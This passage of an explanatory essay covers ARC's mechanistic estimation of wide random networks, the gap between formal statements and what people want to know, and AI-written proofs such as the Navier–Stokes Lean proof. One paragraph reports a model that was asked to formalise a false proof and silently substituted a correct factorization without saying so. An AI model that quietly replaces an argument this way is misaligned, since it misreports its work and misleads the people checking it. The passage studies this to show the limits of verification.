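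In later layers, the totals no longer follow exact bell curves, and the neurons vary together. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) pass a summary of the activations from layer to layer. It contains the averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher-order cumulants, which measure the departure from a bell curve. If the summary goes up to order K, the average squared error shrinks roughly as 1/n^K, where n is the width.

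For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight hidden layers the method did worse than sampling in some settings. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the activation functions are polynomials and the required accuracy is high enough, the advantage over sampling at a fixed depth grows in proportion to the network's width.

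The results for rare events matter more for safety, since such events hardly affect the average loss. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples take. That many samples would almost always include no examples of the event, giving an estimate of zero.

So far the method has been applied only to networks with random weights, and it doesn't track the structure that training adds. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The researchers expect the step to trained networks to be much harder. They also note that their code often takes longer to run than sampling, despite doing less arithmetic, because they have not optimised it.

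ARC conjectures more broadly that reasoning from a network's structure can match or beat sampling for any quantity that sampling can estimate. The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests that this principle could formally define mechanistic interpretability. Wu and colleagues point out that if this bold conjecture is true, someone who knew how two chess networks were trained should be able to estimate how often one beats the other without having them play.

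In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. ARC's plan also requires that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives that less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. These are one person's guesses, but he has more reason than most to be optimistic.

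### What a formal statement leaves out

All these methods concern a formal statement, which can be quite different from what people want to know. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, so a proof about the small transformers covers their whole task, at least when every input is equally likely. The networks that Katz's group checked in 2017 advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The group proved, for example, that some of them never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain distances and speeds. Avoiding that error is important for flying safely, but safe flight requires much more.

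A robustness certificate for a scan proves less than a doctor wants. It establishes that the network gives similar scans the same diagnosis, but that diagnosis could be wrong. "Similar" means close pixel by pixel, so the certificate may not cover a scan of the same patient from another machine.

ARC's programme has this problem too. ARC plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This requires a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The function can be slow and impractical, but people still have to choose it, and they disagree about what a good state of the world is.

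### When the proof and the paper differ

People can misjudge what a computer has checked even in mathematics, which should be an easier case because its statements are usually precise. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time. The company released a long paper and a proof in Lean.

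*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes where the two differ. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. An estimate involving pressure differs in both its formula and its argument.

They show how this can happen with a school algebra problem. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The false factorization gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the code, a model passes even when it replaces a bad argument without saying so.

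Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the Lean check gives no assurance that the argument in the paper is correct, and that argument is what people would read to learn from the proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve this, because someone would have to check the translation.

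Suppose an AI system supplied a safety case for a network that detects pneumonia in scans, with a Lean proof that the network's error rate is below 1% and a readable account of how it recognises the disease. If the formal statement described the right network and the right population of scans, a hospital could rely on the error rate even if the readable account was wrong.

### Proofs that nobody understands yet

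A correct proof can also teach people very little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper but found it very hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the paper could advance the field after serious rewriting.

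Vedomosti's Russian summary of a Financial Times report describes a similar case in number theory. Dongryul Kim, a researcher in London, found that an OpenAI proof simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and published it in Lean. Experts were still assessing it when the report came out. Kim's supervisor, Ana Caraiani, sees the result as largely a victory for human mathematics because it uses structures that people built. She also thinks it is important to know why an answer is right.

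How much this matters for neural networks depends on the question. People can rely on a guarantee without understanding its proof, as long as they understand the statement and trust the checker. With the training and mechanism questions, they mostly want understanding. A machine-written theory that predicted every network's test error would meet several of Simon and colleagues' requirements, but if nobody could follow it, it would fail their requirement that the theory be intuitive.

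AI systems have so far contributed a little to the mathematics around deep learning. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed the support for two results about networks. In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Pro had improved a theorem about gradient descent on convex losses. The theorem gives learning rates at which no step can lower the loss by more than the step before it. For losses whose curvature is at most L, the original paper had proved this for rates up to 1/L, and GPT-5 Pro extended the limit to 1.5/L. The paper's human authors had meanwhile raised it to 1.75/L, the highest possible.

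Two months later, Uijeong Jang and Ernest Ryu published a proof, found with ChatGPT's help, that a form of momentum Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983 settles at a single solution on convex losses. People can follow both proofs, but neither covers the nonconvex losses of deep networks. According to Christiano, ARC's researchers also use AI extensively. No machine-written result about deep networks seems to be on the scale of the Navier–Stokes one yet.

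Christiano worries that people may not be able to understand AI-written solutions quickly enough to trust and use them. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is encouraging because a much simpler proof appeared within about a month. But the problem was famous, and several leading experts worked on it. A proof about one network's weights would attract far fewer readers, and the supplier might retrain the network before any of them finished reading.
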